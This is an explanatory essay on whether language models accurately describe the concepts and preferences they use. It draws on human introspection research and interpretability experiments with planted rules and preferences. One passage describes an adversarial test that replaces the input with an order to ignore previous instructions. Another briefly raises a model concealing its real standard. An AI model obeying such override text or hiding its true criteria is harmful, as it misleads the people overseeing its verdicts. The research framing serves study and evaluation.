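# Detecting an AI's mistaken reports about its own concepts

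## What it means for an AI to misdescribe its own concepts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can define almost any ordinary word. It can also apply the word, for example by flagging a message as harmful, marking a claim as true, or ranking complaints by urgency. But a model can give a textbook definition of "harm" and still sort cases by some other standard. A self-report is a statement a model makes about itself, and the self-reports of interest here describe what one of its concepts covers. Research on when to believe them draws on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and on the psychology of introspection, because psychologists have studied the same question in people for much longer. Asking the model whether its definition is accurate only produces another self-report, so researchers have to check the definition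 in some other way.

### One word, three standards

Suppose a company uses a model to screen its users' messages for harm. By "harm" people mean, roughly, that someone ends up worse off in body, mind, money or reputation. When an employee asks the model for its criterion, it gives a similar stated definition, that harm is damage to a person's physical, emotional or financial wellbeing. Its concept in use is the standard its verdicts actually follow, which in this case is whether a message contains violent words. Threats tend to contain such words and friendly messages don't, so the screening looks fine for months. Then the model flags a surgeon's notes on an amputation and lets through a polite letter that persuades a widow to give up her savings.

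A model's concept in use is whatever rule best predicts its verdicts, including verdicts on messages it has not yet seen. Nobody observes this rule directly, and there may be no simple one. The human meaning is also imprecise, since people disagree about whether an insult is a harm. A mismatch is worth worrying about only where the model's verdicts fall outside the range of human disagreement.

An AI's stated definition of a concept and the concept it actually uses can each match the human meaning or differ from it. This gives five combinations, because when both differ from the human meaning, they may or may not differ in the same way.

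| Stated definition | Concept in use | What a user meets |
|---|---|---|
| Human meaning | Human meaning | A sound definition and sound verdicts |
| Human meaning | Something else | A sound definition and wrong verdicts in unusual cases |
| Something else | Human meaning | An odd definition and sound verdicts |
| Something else | The same something else | An odd definition that correctly predicts odd verdicts |
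| Something else | A different something else | An odd definition that fails to predict odd verdicts |

A model's definition of a concept is worrying when it matches the human one but the model actually uses a different concept. The employee compares the definition with her own understanding of the word, finds that they match, and stops looking. If the model had written that harm is the presence of violent words, she would have seen the problem at once and could have planned around it. A model that sorts well but defines badly is mostly a nuisance. This is a familiar problem, since plenty of people recognise consent when they see it but would struggle to define it.

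### How a sincere definition goes wrong

A model can misdescribe its own concepts without lying. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. That writing contains many definitions and discussions of harm, and training strengthens whatever internal computation predicts them well, so the model learns how people finish the sentence "harm is…". When it sorts messages by whether they are harmful, it may rely on different computation, which training shaped on other material. No step in this process compares the definition with the sorting and corrects one to match the other. The two may well share some internal computation, in which case they will often agree, but only as a by-product of that overlap.

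*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* considers whether each stage of training rewards self-knowledge. When a model is learning to predict text, understanding human writers helps it more than understanding itself. Developers next adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer, where knowing what users like helps. Finally, they train it on problems with checkable answers, such as code and mathematical proofs. The model learns from its own output at this stage, so self-knowledge might conceivably help, but the model could also reread that output as it would any other text. The essay adds that an ability to report on one internal state need not extend to others. An accurate description of a model's standard for "urgent" is therefore not enough reason to trust its description of its standard for "harm".

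This argument is about incentives, and training can produce abilities that nobody set out to reward. The argument is a reason not to assume that self-reports are accurate, but it doesn't prove that they are inaccurate. The essay grants that developers could probably train for introspection if they tried.

Psychologists call the human version of this error confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, adopts Coltheart and Turner's definition, under which a person confabulates when she lacks access to the answer to a question about herself, answers anyway instead of admitting that she doesn't know, and does not intend to deceive. A model's false report can be "sincere" in a similarly limited sense, meaning that the model is not withholding a truer account of its standard while it writes the false one. This use of the word assumes nothing about whether the model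 has beliefs or feelings.

### What people get wrong about themselves

The classic evidence that people misreport what influenced their judgments comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When an interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

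The stocking experiment is not conclusive. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that position caused the decision but was not part of the deciding itself, so failing to notice it is not a failure of introspection. That may defend human introspection, but it does little to defend an AI's definition of harm, because the employee in the example wants to know what causes the AI's verdicts.

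The argument relies more on a less famous experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long application file for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated the applicant on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details across readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it described superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. This let them measure how much each detail affected the ratings. They then asked the readers how much each detail had influenced them. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered only general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

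| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Each correlation is based on only five details, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. Readers and observers gave nearly the same answers throughout. The readers' reports about liking, sympathy and flexibility had almost no relation to what had influenced them. Their reports about intelligence were very accurate, but the observers, with a correlation of .98, were just as accurate without having read anything.

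Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same shared theories about what influences what. Everyone believes, correctly, that academic credentials affect judgements of intelligence. But hardly anyone believes that expecting to meet a person makes her seem more sympathetic, so people cannot report this kind of effect when it happens to them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed replacing simple accuracy with a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

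Their critics accepted less of this than its fame suggests. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) objected to treating the similarity between subjects' and observers' answers as evidence that subjects lack access. The objection has merit, since a person with perfect insight and an observer with a perfect theory would also give identical answers. Matching answers therefore don't show whether the person has access.

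More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films to watch, each with nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given to each attribute, and compared these estimates with the weights people reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Unlike in earlier work, participants' reports were more accurate than the guesses of observers, who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy. The results may differ partly because older studies of such choices assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, which Morris and colleagues found was true of only 40% of people.

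So people do have some inside knowledge of their own standards, at least for choices of this kind, and the most pessimistic reading of the 1977 work went too far. Both sides reached their conclusions by the same comparison, and that method is the part that carries over to machines.

### Privileged access and the observer baseline

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states when they can know them in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a hungry person can feel but others have to infer from signs. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measurable version for AI systems. A model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of compute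 or less. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) similarly requires a model to explain itself better than a second model that has equal resources and can see the first one's inputs and outputs. The limit on resources matters because an observer with enough of them could run a copy of the model and watch what it does.

In the screening example, the observer baseline might come from a second model that reads a few hundred of the first model's verdicts and writes its own definition of what the first model counts as harm. Someone then uses each model's definition to predict the first model's verdicts on new messages. If both definitions predict 80 out of 100 verdicts correctly, the self-report has added nothing to what the record of verdicts already contained, though 80 might have looked impressive without the comparison.

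Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require an introspective report to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. A model's dictionary-style definition of "harm" gives no sign of meeting that condition, because any fluent speaker could have written the same definition for any model, given only the question.

The source of a definition matters to the company because it affects when the definition is accurate. A definition that comes from human text will be right when the model sorts as people do and wrong when it doesn't, so it fails in the cases that would make anyone want to ask for one. The readers of the application file were likewise accurate about intelligence, where common opinion was correct, and inaccurate where it wasn't. If a model had privileged access to its own concepts, its accuracy would not depend on sorting as people do, but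 so far the evidence for such access in language models is patchy. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge it possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

### Three ways to check from outside

One way to test a definition is to look for boundary cases, which are messages on which two plausible versions of the concept disagree, such as the surgeon's notes and the letter to the widow. Ordinary messages are nearly useless because most of them fit both "damages someone's wellbeing" and "contains violent words", or neither, and even a thousand such messages would not distinguish the two. Any case that the definition misclassifies is a counterexample to it. The method requires someone to think of the right alternative definition, and a tester who never suspects that the concept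 is about vocabulary may never write the courteous letter. The definition must also be precise enough to classify the case. People could argue over whether an amputation that saves a life counts as "damage to wellbeing", and a generous reader can make a vague definition fit almost anything.

A paraphrase test asks a model the same question in different words ("Is this message harmful?", "Would this message hurt anyone?") and counts how often the answer changes. It requires no rival concept or agreed right answer. Frequent changes suggest that the answers depend on the wording, in which case there may be no stable concept for a definition to describe. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model that looks only for violent words can also answer consistently. The test can also mislead when the paraphrases differ in meaning. "Hurt" is a little narrower than "harm", so a model that answers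 the two questions differently may be responding to that difference.

The remaining approach compares the definition with what researchers can read from inside the model. As a neural network processes a message, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers gather the activations for many messages that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone. If the probe also succeeds on new messages, the activations contain information about harm, and researchers can ask whether that information matches the stated definition. Barez and colleagues recount that earlier work used probes to test whether a layer's activations carried information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. They caution that researchers must be careful about what they infer from the presence of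 information in a network. A model might compute that the letter will cost the widow her savings but not use this in its verdict, so researchers need to test a probe's validity before comparing it with a definition.

Each of these checks can expose a mismatch between how a model defines a concept and how it applies it, but none can show the cause. A model that had learned to conceal its real standard would give the employee the same evidence as a model that couldn't identify that standard. Either one would define harm flawlessly, but flag the surgeon and approve the swindle.

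## Models asked to state rules and preferences that experimenters planted

Nobody can look up the standard a model really uses for "harm", so a company that doubts its model's definition has nothing certain to compare it with. Experimenters get around this by choosing a rule themselves, getting a model to follow it through labelled examples or extra training, and then asking the model what the rule is. They score the self-report against the planted rule, which serves as the ground truth because it is known independently of what the model says. This works only if the model has learned that rule and not another rule that gives the same answers, and much of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments comes from that condition.

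### Rules about five-word strings

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, called ArticulateRules. It has 29 types of rule, such as "starts with the word W", "repeats the word W" and "contains a digit", where W can be any word. Each input is a string of five lower-case words or numbers, such as "song rome rain snow paris", labelled True if it fits the rule and False if it doesn't. A model reads a few dozen labelled strings and then labels a new one. In a separate task, it reads a similar list and has to write down the rule or pick it from two options.

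Ordinary strings leave a lot open. Suppose every string with "dog" in it has the label True and every string without it has the label False. "Contains the word dog" fits these labels, but so does "contains the word dog, in capitals or not", because none of the strings has any capitals. Only a string containing "DOG" separates the two rules. Until someone tries one, nobody can tell which rule the model has learned, or even which rule the experimenters meant. (In the dataset, capitals don't count as a match. One sample prompt, for a rule about the word "connect", labels a string with "CONNECT" as False.)

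"DOG" is a boundary case, and Sherburn and colleagues produced many such cases by altering strings in 15 ways, which they call adversarial attacks. Some attacks change the key word, for example by misspelling it, translating it, splitting it with a space or adding asterisks for bold or italics. Others add or remove words around it. The most direct attack replaces the string with an order to ignore previous instructions and label the input True.

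The test covered only the three rules each model had classified best. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, and the older GPT-3 did so 7% of the time. These figures don't cover the other 26 rules, which were presumably harder. GPT-3 scored low even though it could sort the strings, correctly labelling 99% of ordinary strings and 90% of altered ones on its three best rules. When the models had to choose between the right rule and a wrong one, GPT-3 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 was right every time.

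Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a small set of examples. They used 300 ordinary problems, kept ten rules on which GPT-3 then made no mistakes, and added 500 problems with altered strings. The fine-tuned model labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly on all ten rules. When they asked it to state the rules, it failed in all 200 attempts.

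Training on correct explanations barely helped. In each run, the experimenters trained the model on explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth. Accuracy rose above zero for three of the ten rules, to 40%, 15% and 5%. The model often named the right word but gave the wrong condition for it. For example, when the rule was that a string does not contain "suffix", the model answered that the string contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s".

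### Which rule had the model learned?

A score of zero is evidence against the model's self-knowledge only if the model was following the planted rules. Sherburn and colleagues checked this by leaving one kind of attack out of the training and then testing the model only on that kind. They had suggested 90% accuracy on unfamiliar attacks as a reasonable standard. The model scored above 90% on all ten rules when the omitted attack was the order to ignore instructions, but on only six when it was inserted spaces and three when it was asterisks.

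For "contains the word W", the model that had never trained on asterisks labelled only 70% of the asterisked strings correctly. So what it had learned matched the planted rule closely on familiar kinds of string, but less well on an unfamiliar kind. The final model had trained on all fifteen attacks in the set, so its results don't show whether it would have the same problem with a new one.

The grading allowed for the possibility that GPT-3 was following a rule slightly different from "contains the word dog", in which case failing to state that rule would not obviously be a mistake. A statement that differed from the planted rule still counted as correct if it described the model's own behaviour on a wide range of strings. Sherburn and colleagues themselves read hundreds of the statements and found none like this. Every wrong statement also contradicted the labelled examples in the prompt.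 GPT-3's score of zero is therefore decent evidence that it could not describe its sorting even roughly. The score isn't evidence about finer errors, because nobody knows the finer details of the correct answer.

Sherburn and colleagues offer an untested guess about why the model sorted so well but described its sorting so badly. Fine-tuning may have done little more than attach a simple classifier to GPT-3's final activations, and the model would have no way to put such a classifier into words. Training on 800 examples with one-word answers may also have damaged GPT-3's ability to write explanations, but that can't fully explain the result, since GPT-3 did badly before any fine-tuning.

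### Why finite tests never settle a rule

Testing unfamiliar attacks reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with a perfect score on "contains the word lizard" might be using the rule "contains the word lizard or zyrpluk", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. The two rules agree on every string anyone would normally write. A tester who thinks of "zyrpluk" can rule that one out with a single string, but a similar rule exists for every other nonsense word, so infinitely many rules will fit however many cases she tries. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it applies to people's concepts as much as to a model's.

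Sherburn and colleagues accept the point and aim to get as close as is feasible. They also note that a model trained on human text is unlikely to have learned a rule about "zyrpluk". That seems right, and a difference that never comes up in practice would do no harm anyway. Their argument is less reassuring about the screening model's rule, "contains violent words", which is easy to learn from ordinary messages and gives wrong answers on real ones. So a tester can safely ignore most of the infinitely many rival rules, as long as she rules out the ones that are both likely and harmful.

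### Random cases and targeted cases

The number of tests needed to exclude a rival rule depends on how often the two rules disagree. If they give different labels on a fraction δ of inputs, a random input fails to separate them with probability 1 − δ, so N independent random inputs all fail with probability (1 − δ)^N.

If the rules differ on 1% of ordinary inputs, 100 random tests have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing the difference. Suppose the tester instead writes boundary cases with the rival rule in mind, and the two rules differ on 30% of them. Ten of these cases have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of missing the difference. She would need about 355 random inputs to do equally well.

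A rate of 30% is realistic for targeted cases. In ArticulateRules, the weakest of the 15 attacks fooled GPT-3 on 32% of strings and the strongest on 93%. GPT-3 fine-tuned only on ordinary strings made no mistakes on ordinary test strings for the rule "contains the word W", but got only 45% right when the strings had asterisks. Someone who had tested it only on ordinary strings would have concluded that it had mastered the rule.

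Targeted cases reveal only the differences the tester suspects, and they don't show how often a difference matters. A model that gets 30% of boundary cases wrong might get only one real message in a thousand wrong, and measuring that rate requires a random sample of real messages. The arithmetic also assumes the model applies its rule consistently. If the model sometimes makes random errors, one surprising label is weak evidence, and the tester should look for a pattern across several similar cases.

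In practice there are many rivals to exclude at once. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, prove a bound that covers this. If there are R rivals, and each differs from the true rule on at least a fraction δ of cases, the chance that any of them survives N random cases is at most R(1 − δ)^N. (They draw equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so their δ is the average of the two rates of disagreement.)

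With δ at 10%, a tester needs 29 cases to get this chance below 5% for one rival, and 94 cases for a thousand rivals. If δ falls to 1%, the tester needs 986 cases for a thousand rivals. So the number of rivals matters much less than how often they disagree with the true rule, which is another reason to choose cases where they disagree often. The bound doesn't help with "zyrpluk", because R is infinite there and δ can be zero.

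### Examples that do fix the rule

Liu and colleagues used this reasoning to design an experiment without the ambiguity of ArticulateRules. They planted 48 concepts that label an item as helping or hurting. Each item has seven or eight features, each of which is low, medium or high, and at most four features affect the label. A concept might require, for example, that feature 1 is medium or high and that feature 5 is low or medium. Some concepts require all of their conditions to hold, some at least one, and some a minimum number, such as two out of three. The prompt gives the model 100 or 200 labelled items and tells it which of these forms the rule takes.

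A computer search then checked every rule the format allows. With 100 examples, only the planted rule fitted the labels for 47 of the 48 concepts, and with 200 examples, for all 48. For the hardest group of concepts, a median of about 41,500 rival rules still fitted after five examples, 660 after twelve and four after thirty. Liu and colleagues thus avoid the "zyrpluk" problem by restricting which rules count, and within those limits a wrong answer can't be blamed on ambiguous evidence.

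The researchers tested four fairly old open-weight models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B). Across the three forms of rule, the models labelled new items correctly 67% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also asked each model to write out the rule, then applied the written rule to new items. The written rules gave the correct label only 50% to 63% of the time, so some were no better than guessing.

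The models named nearly all the features, 6.6 to 7.5 on average, and never identified exactly the right set. They often included levels that the planted rule excluded. When a rule required a minimum number of conditions, three of the four models nearly always erred by setting that number too high. Liu and colleagues call this over-specification.

This ruins a definition when, for example, the rule is that an item helps if it meets at least one condition. If a model lists seven features and accepts two of the three levels for each, a random item has only a 1 in 2,187 chance of failing every condition, so the stated rule classifies almost everything as helpful. Such a rule would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of helpful and hurtful items, and the stated rules of this form scored 50% or 51%.

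The models mislabelled 17% to 33% of new items, so the concept they used was not quite the planted one. A stated rule could therefore be wrong about the planted concept and still be right about how the model was sorting. Comparing the rule with the model's labels item by item is a better test of whether the model misdescribed its own concept. For Qwen2.5-72B, the stated rule was wrong on 84 items that the model had labelled correctly, and right on 18 that it had labelled wrongly. As there are only two labels, the rule contradicted the model's own label on all 102. Across the four models, the stated rules gave the opposite label for 32% to 39% of the items the models had labelled correctly.

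Liu and colleagues also gave the models hints. When the prompt named the relevant features, the models recovered between 19% and 84% of the rules that require every condition, but none of the other rules. When it also gave the right levels, they recovered at least 81% of the rules that require either every condition or at least one. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models only had to copy the hint.

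Mistral's success on rules that require at least one condition fell from 100% to 16% when the prompt included a bad hint, one incorrect level for each feature, even though the model still had all the labelled examples to check the hint against. If someone suggests part of a definition while asking a model for one, the model may just repeat the suggestion. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to criticise and revise their rules, didn't reliably help.

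Training helped a great deal. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 planted concepts and then tested it on new ones.

| Training | New items labelled correctly | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and labelling items | 98% | 97% |

The model trained only to state rules could define a concept almost perfectly but could no longer sort by it. This is an extreme, artificial version of a failure that models also show with ordinary concepts. Training on both tasks fixed the problem, and the improvement carried over to forms of rule the model had not trained on. So a model can do either task without being able to do the other, and it can learn both if its training rewards both. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work for a concept as loose as harm, for which nobody could write 3,000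 correct definitions.

### Preferences that the model has to remember

In all these experiments, the labelled examples were still in the prompt when the model stated the rule, so a correct answer didn't require self-knowledge. An outside observer could have worked out the rule from the same examples, and Sherburn and colleagues found that 16 were enough for a person to do so. To test a model's self-knowledge, experimenters have to remove the examples from the prompt.

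Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used fine-tuning to plant preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers with names from fiction, each shopping for a different kind of product. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each product had five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100. A shopper always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The models trained on 50 choices per shopper and never saw the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess his preferences from common sense.

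A model may not end up using the planted weights, as ArticulateRules had already shown for rules. Plunkett and colleagues therefore estimated the weights from the choices that each model made after training. Suppose condos range from 500 to 2,500 square feet and ceilings from 8 to 12 feet. Condo A has 1,500 square feet and 9-foot ceilings, and condo B has 1,000 square feet and 11-foot ceilings. The researchers divide each difference between the options by the range of that feature, so A is ahead by 500/2,000 = 0.25 on area and behind by 2/4 = 0.5 on height. If the other features are equal, choosing A means that 0.25 × (area weight) is greater than 0.5 × (height weight). A shopper who likes both space and high ceilings and chooses A must therefore care more than twice as much about area as about ceiling height.

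Each choice adds another constraint of this kind. Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅))

Here each d is the scaled difference on one feature and each w is the weight to be estimated. Roughly, the regression finds the weights that make the model's actual choices most probable. Plunkett and colleagues fitted it to 50 new choices for each shopper. The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

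They then asked each model, in fresh conversations that contained none of its choices, how heavily it weighed each feature when choosing for a given shopper. They averaged the answers to ten such questions and compared the averages with the estimated weights. This method scores the reports against the weights the model used in its choices, rather than the weights the experimenters tried to plant.

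| Whose reports, and about which preferences | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, about the planted preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on choices, about the planted preferences | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Model trained on choices, about preferences nobody planted | .46 | .40 |
| The same model after training on correct reports | .71 | .70 |

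The original models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices, made guesses that were almost unrelated to the planted preferences, so a model needed to have learned from the choices to do well. At a correlation of .54, the reported weights still account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights behind the choices. Some of the remaining error may come from noise in the estimates, since 50 choices don't determine five weights exactly.

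The improvement came from a second round of fine-tuning, in which the models saw the correct weights for half of the shoppers. The researchers tested the models on the other half, so they couldn't repeat weights they had seen. Plunkett and colleagues consider the resulting accuracy similar to that of people, for whom Morris and colleagues had found a correlation of about .80.

Training on reports also made the models more accurate about 100 new shoppers with no planted preferences. This is encouraging, because most concepts people care about are not planted, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. For these shoppers the models probably chose by common sense, such as by preferring a larger condo, and common sense would also help them guess the weights. Training may have taught them to turn that common sense into more accurate numbers.

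Even for the planted preferences, accurate reports don't prove that a model introspects. Plunkett and colleagues say that learning to make the choices may also have taught the model to describe them. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than the model monitoring its decision. Stored knowledge would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a definition is right, provided that it stays up to date. But further training could change how the model chooses without changing how it describes its choices.

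### Choices learned before reports

A model's descriptions of its preferences can lag behind its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and measured both choices and reports as training went on. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices correlated with the planted weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were .92 and .83. The model learned to report accurately long after it had learned to choose by the planted weights, even though the researchers never trained it on reports.

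Atkinson and colleagues found that models of every size they tested learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report accurately again after training on the planted preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations. They tended to report liking features that made them less likely to choose an option, so a user would be better off ignoring their reports than believing them. The researchers can't explain this result.

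This delay did not appear in Gemma-4, another family of open-weight models, where accuracy in reporting either rose along with accuracy in choosing or stayed low throughout. Among the training runs that produced good choices, some had correlations of at least .8 between reports and choices and the rest had .3 or less, so one could not tell from good choices alone whether a model would report accurately.

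The accuracy of the reports also depended on how the researchers asked. In one run, they let the largest Qwen3 model reason before it answered, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have simulated some choices and worked out the weights from them. This would be useful, but it is closer to observing one's own behaviour than to introspection.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. They removed the changes that training had made, a few layers at a time, to see which ones each model needed. The model that reported accurately relied on changes five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one did. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that had reported badly after normal training, it reported much more accurately and still chose well.

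They suggest that a network has to store a preference in early enough layers for the machinery that produces descriptions to use it. If so, a model whose preferences are stored in later layers could act on them but not describe them. Sherburn and colleagues had guessed something similar about GPT-3.

This suggests a way to assess reports without checking whether they are true. Atkinson and colleagues studied 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They estimated which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting, then measured the overlap as a cosine similarity, where 1 means the two patterns match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity averaged .34 for accurate reporters and .08 for inaccurate ones.

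The two groups overlapped too much for this measure to certify an individual model's reports as accurate. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but they don't treat low similarity as strong evidence that they are inaccurate. Some models that reported accurately had low scores, and the researchers suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but don't come from the process that makes their choices.

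## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

When experimenters plant a rule in a model, such as one about five-word strings, they know what the rule is. Models learn concepts like rhyme and sunk cost from human writing, so the closest thing to a ground truth is what people mean by the word. Researchers can check both a model's definition and its use of the word against that meaning.

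*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that correctly define a concept can also apply it, using 32 concepts. In the opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but failed to write lines that fitted it. When the researchers asked about those lines, GPT-4o seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. "Potemkin understanding" is named after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

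### What an exam takes for granted

Mancoridis and colleagues begin with how people use exams. A teacher who hears a pupil correctly define a haiku as a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. This assumption is reasonable if people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, a pupil who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake.

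They then put this into symbols. Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

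If f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with the correct interpretation, f*, on every keystone question but differs from it elsewhere. This can only happen if the model misinterprets the concept in a way no person would.

Suppose people only ever have one of three ideas of a haiku: that it follows 5-7-5, that it follows 5-8-5, or that it is any three-line poem. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem about traffic is a haiku is then enough to identify people with the right idea, because only they say no. But a model that thinks a haiku is any short poem about nature would also say no. It would pass the test and then reject real haiku about traffic.

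A keystone works by limiting which rules count to the misunderstandings that people have, much as the experiments with planted concepts limit rules to fixed forms. But nobody has a list of those misunderstandings, so nobody can prove that a given question is a keystone.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone, the answer that would show understanding in a person. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Many students, for example, memorise what a Nash equilibrium is but can't find one in a table of payoffs.

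The researchers anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it would classify ten more correctly. Adding the examples to the initial test improved the results only modestly. So a few correct answers didn't reliably predict how these models would do on the next ten, but the simulation doesn't show whether people would do better.

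### Defining, classifying, writing and editing

The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and analogy, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, all now superseded, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions to be correct. They then gave each model three further tasks on each concept it had defined correctly.

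In the classification task, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it had to write an instance that met extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity", or a three-by-three game with no repeated payoffs and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that the concept applied or stopped applying, for instance by completing a haiku with some words missing.

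Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin rate" for how often models misapply concepts they have defined correctly. The rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that random guessing, which would get half of the questions right, would score 1.

Doubling the error rate is reasonable if the model's mistakes come from guessing. A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and flips a coin for the rest gets (1 − k)/2 of all the questions wrong. Doubling this gives 1 − k, the share on which it guessed, so a score of 0.55 would mean that the model guesses on 55% of the questions. A model with a definite but wrong concept makes mistakes for a different reason, so the doubled figure has no obvious meaning for it.

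An online critic of the study halved all three figures, to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. This is right for classification but wrong for generation and editing, which the researchers never doubled, as their detailed results confirm. Two of the models have a generation score of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, as expected if they failed every time. One model's editing score for the biases is 0.64, or seven failures out of eleven, and halving it would imply three and a half failures. The plain failure rates are therefore about 28% for classification and 40% for both generation and editing.

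### How much of the gap is about concepts?

The failure rates varied a lot between subjects. The table below averages the seven models' scores and gives the classification errors without doubling.

| Subject | Misclassified | Failed generation | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at classifying the biases and best at generating examples of them, while in game theory it was the other way round. If the failures came only from bad concepts, we would expect a subject that was hard in one task to be hard in the others. Each task also requires other skills, which probably explain much of the pattern. For example, building a game with no repeated payoffs and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes takes careful arithmetic, so someone who fully understands Pareto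 optimality could still get it wrong.

The labels for the biases are open to dispute. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists, hired through a freelancing site, judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the label. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. Sensible people could disagree about whether this is "naive cynicism", the assumption that one is objective while other people have selfish motives, so a model's answer that differs from the majority's may not be a mistake.

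This objection is much weaker in game theory, where the right answer follows from the numbers. The models still misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples after defining the concepts correctly, so at least some of the gap between defining a concept and applying it is real.

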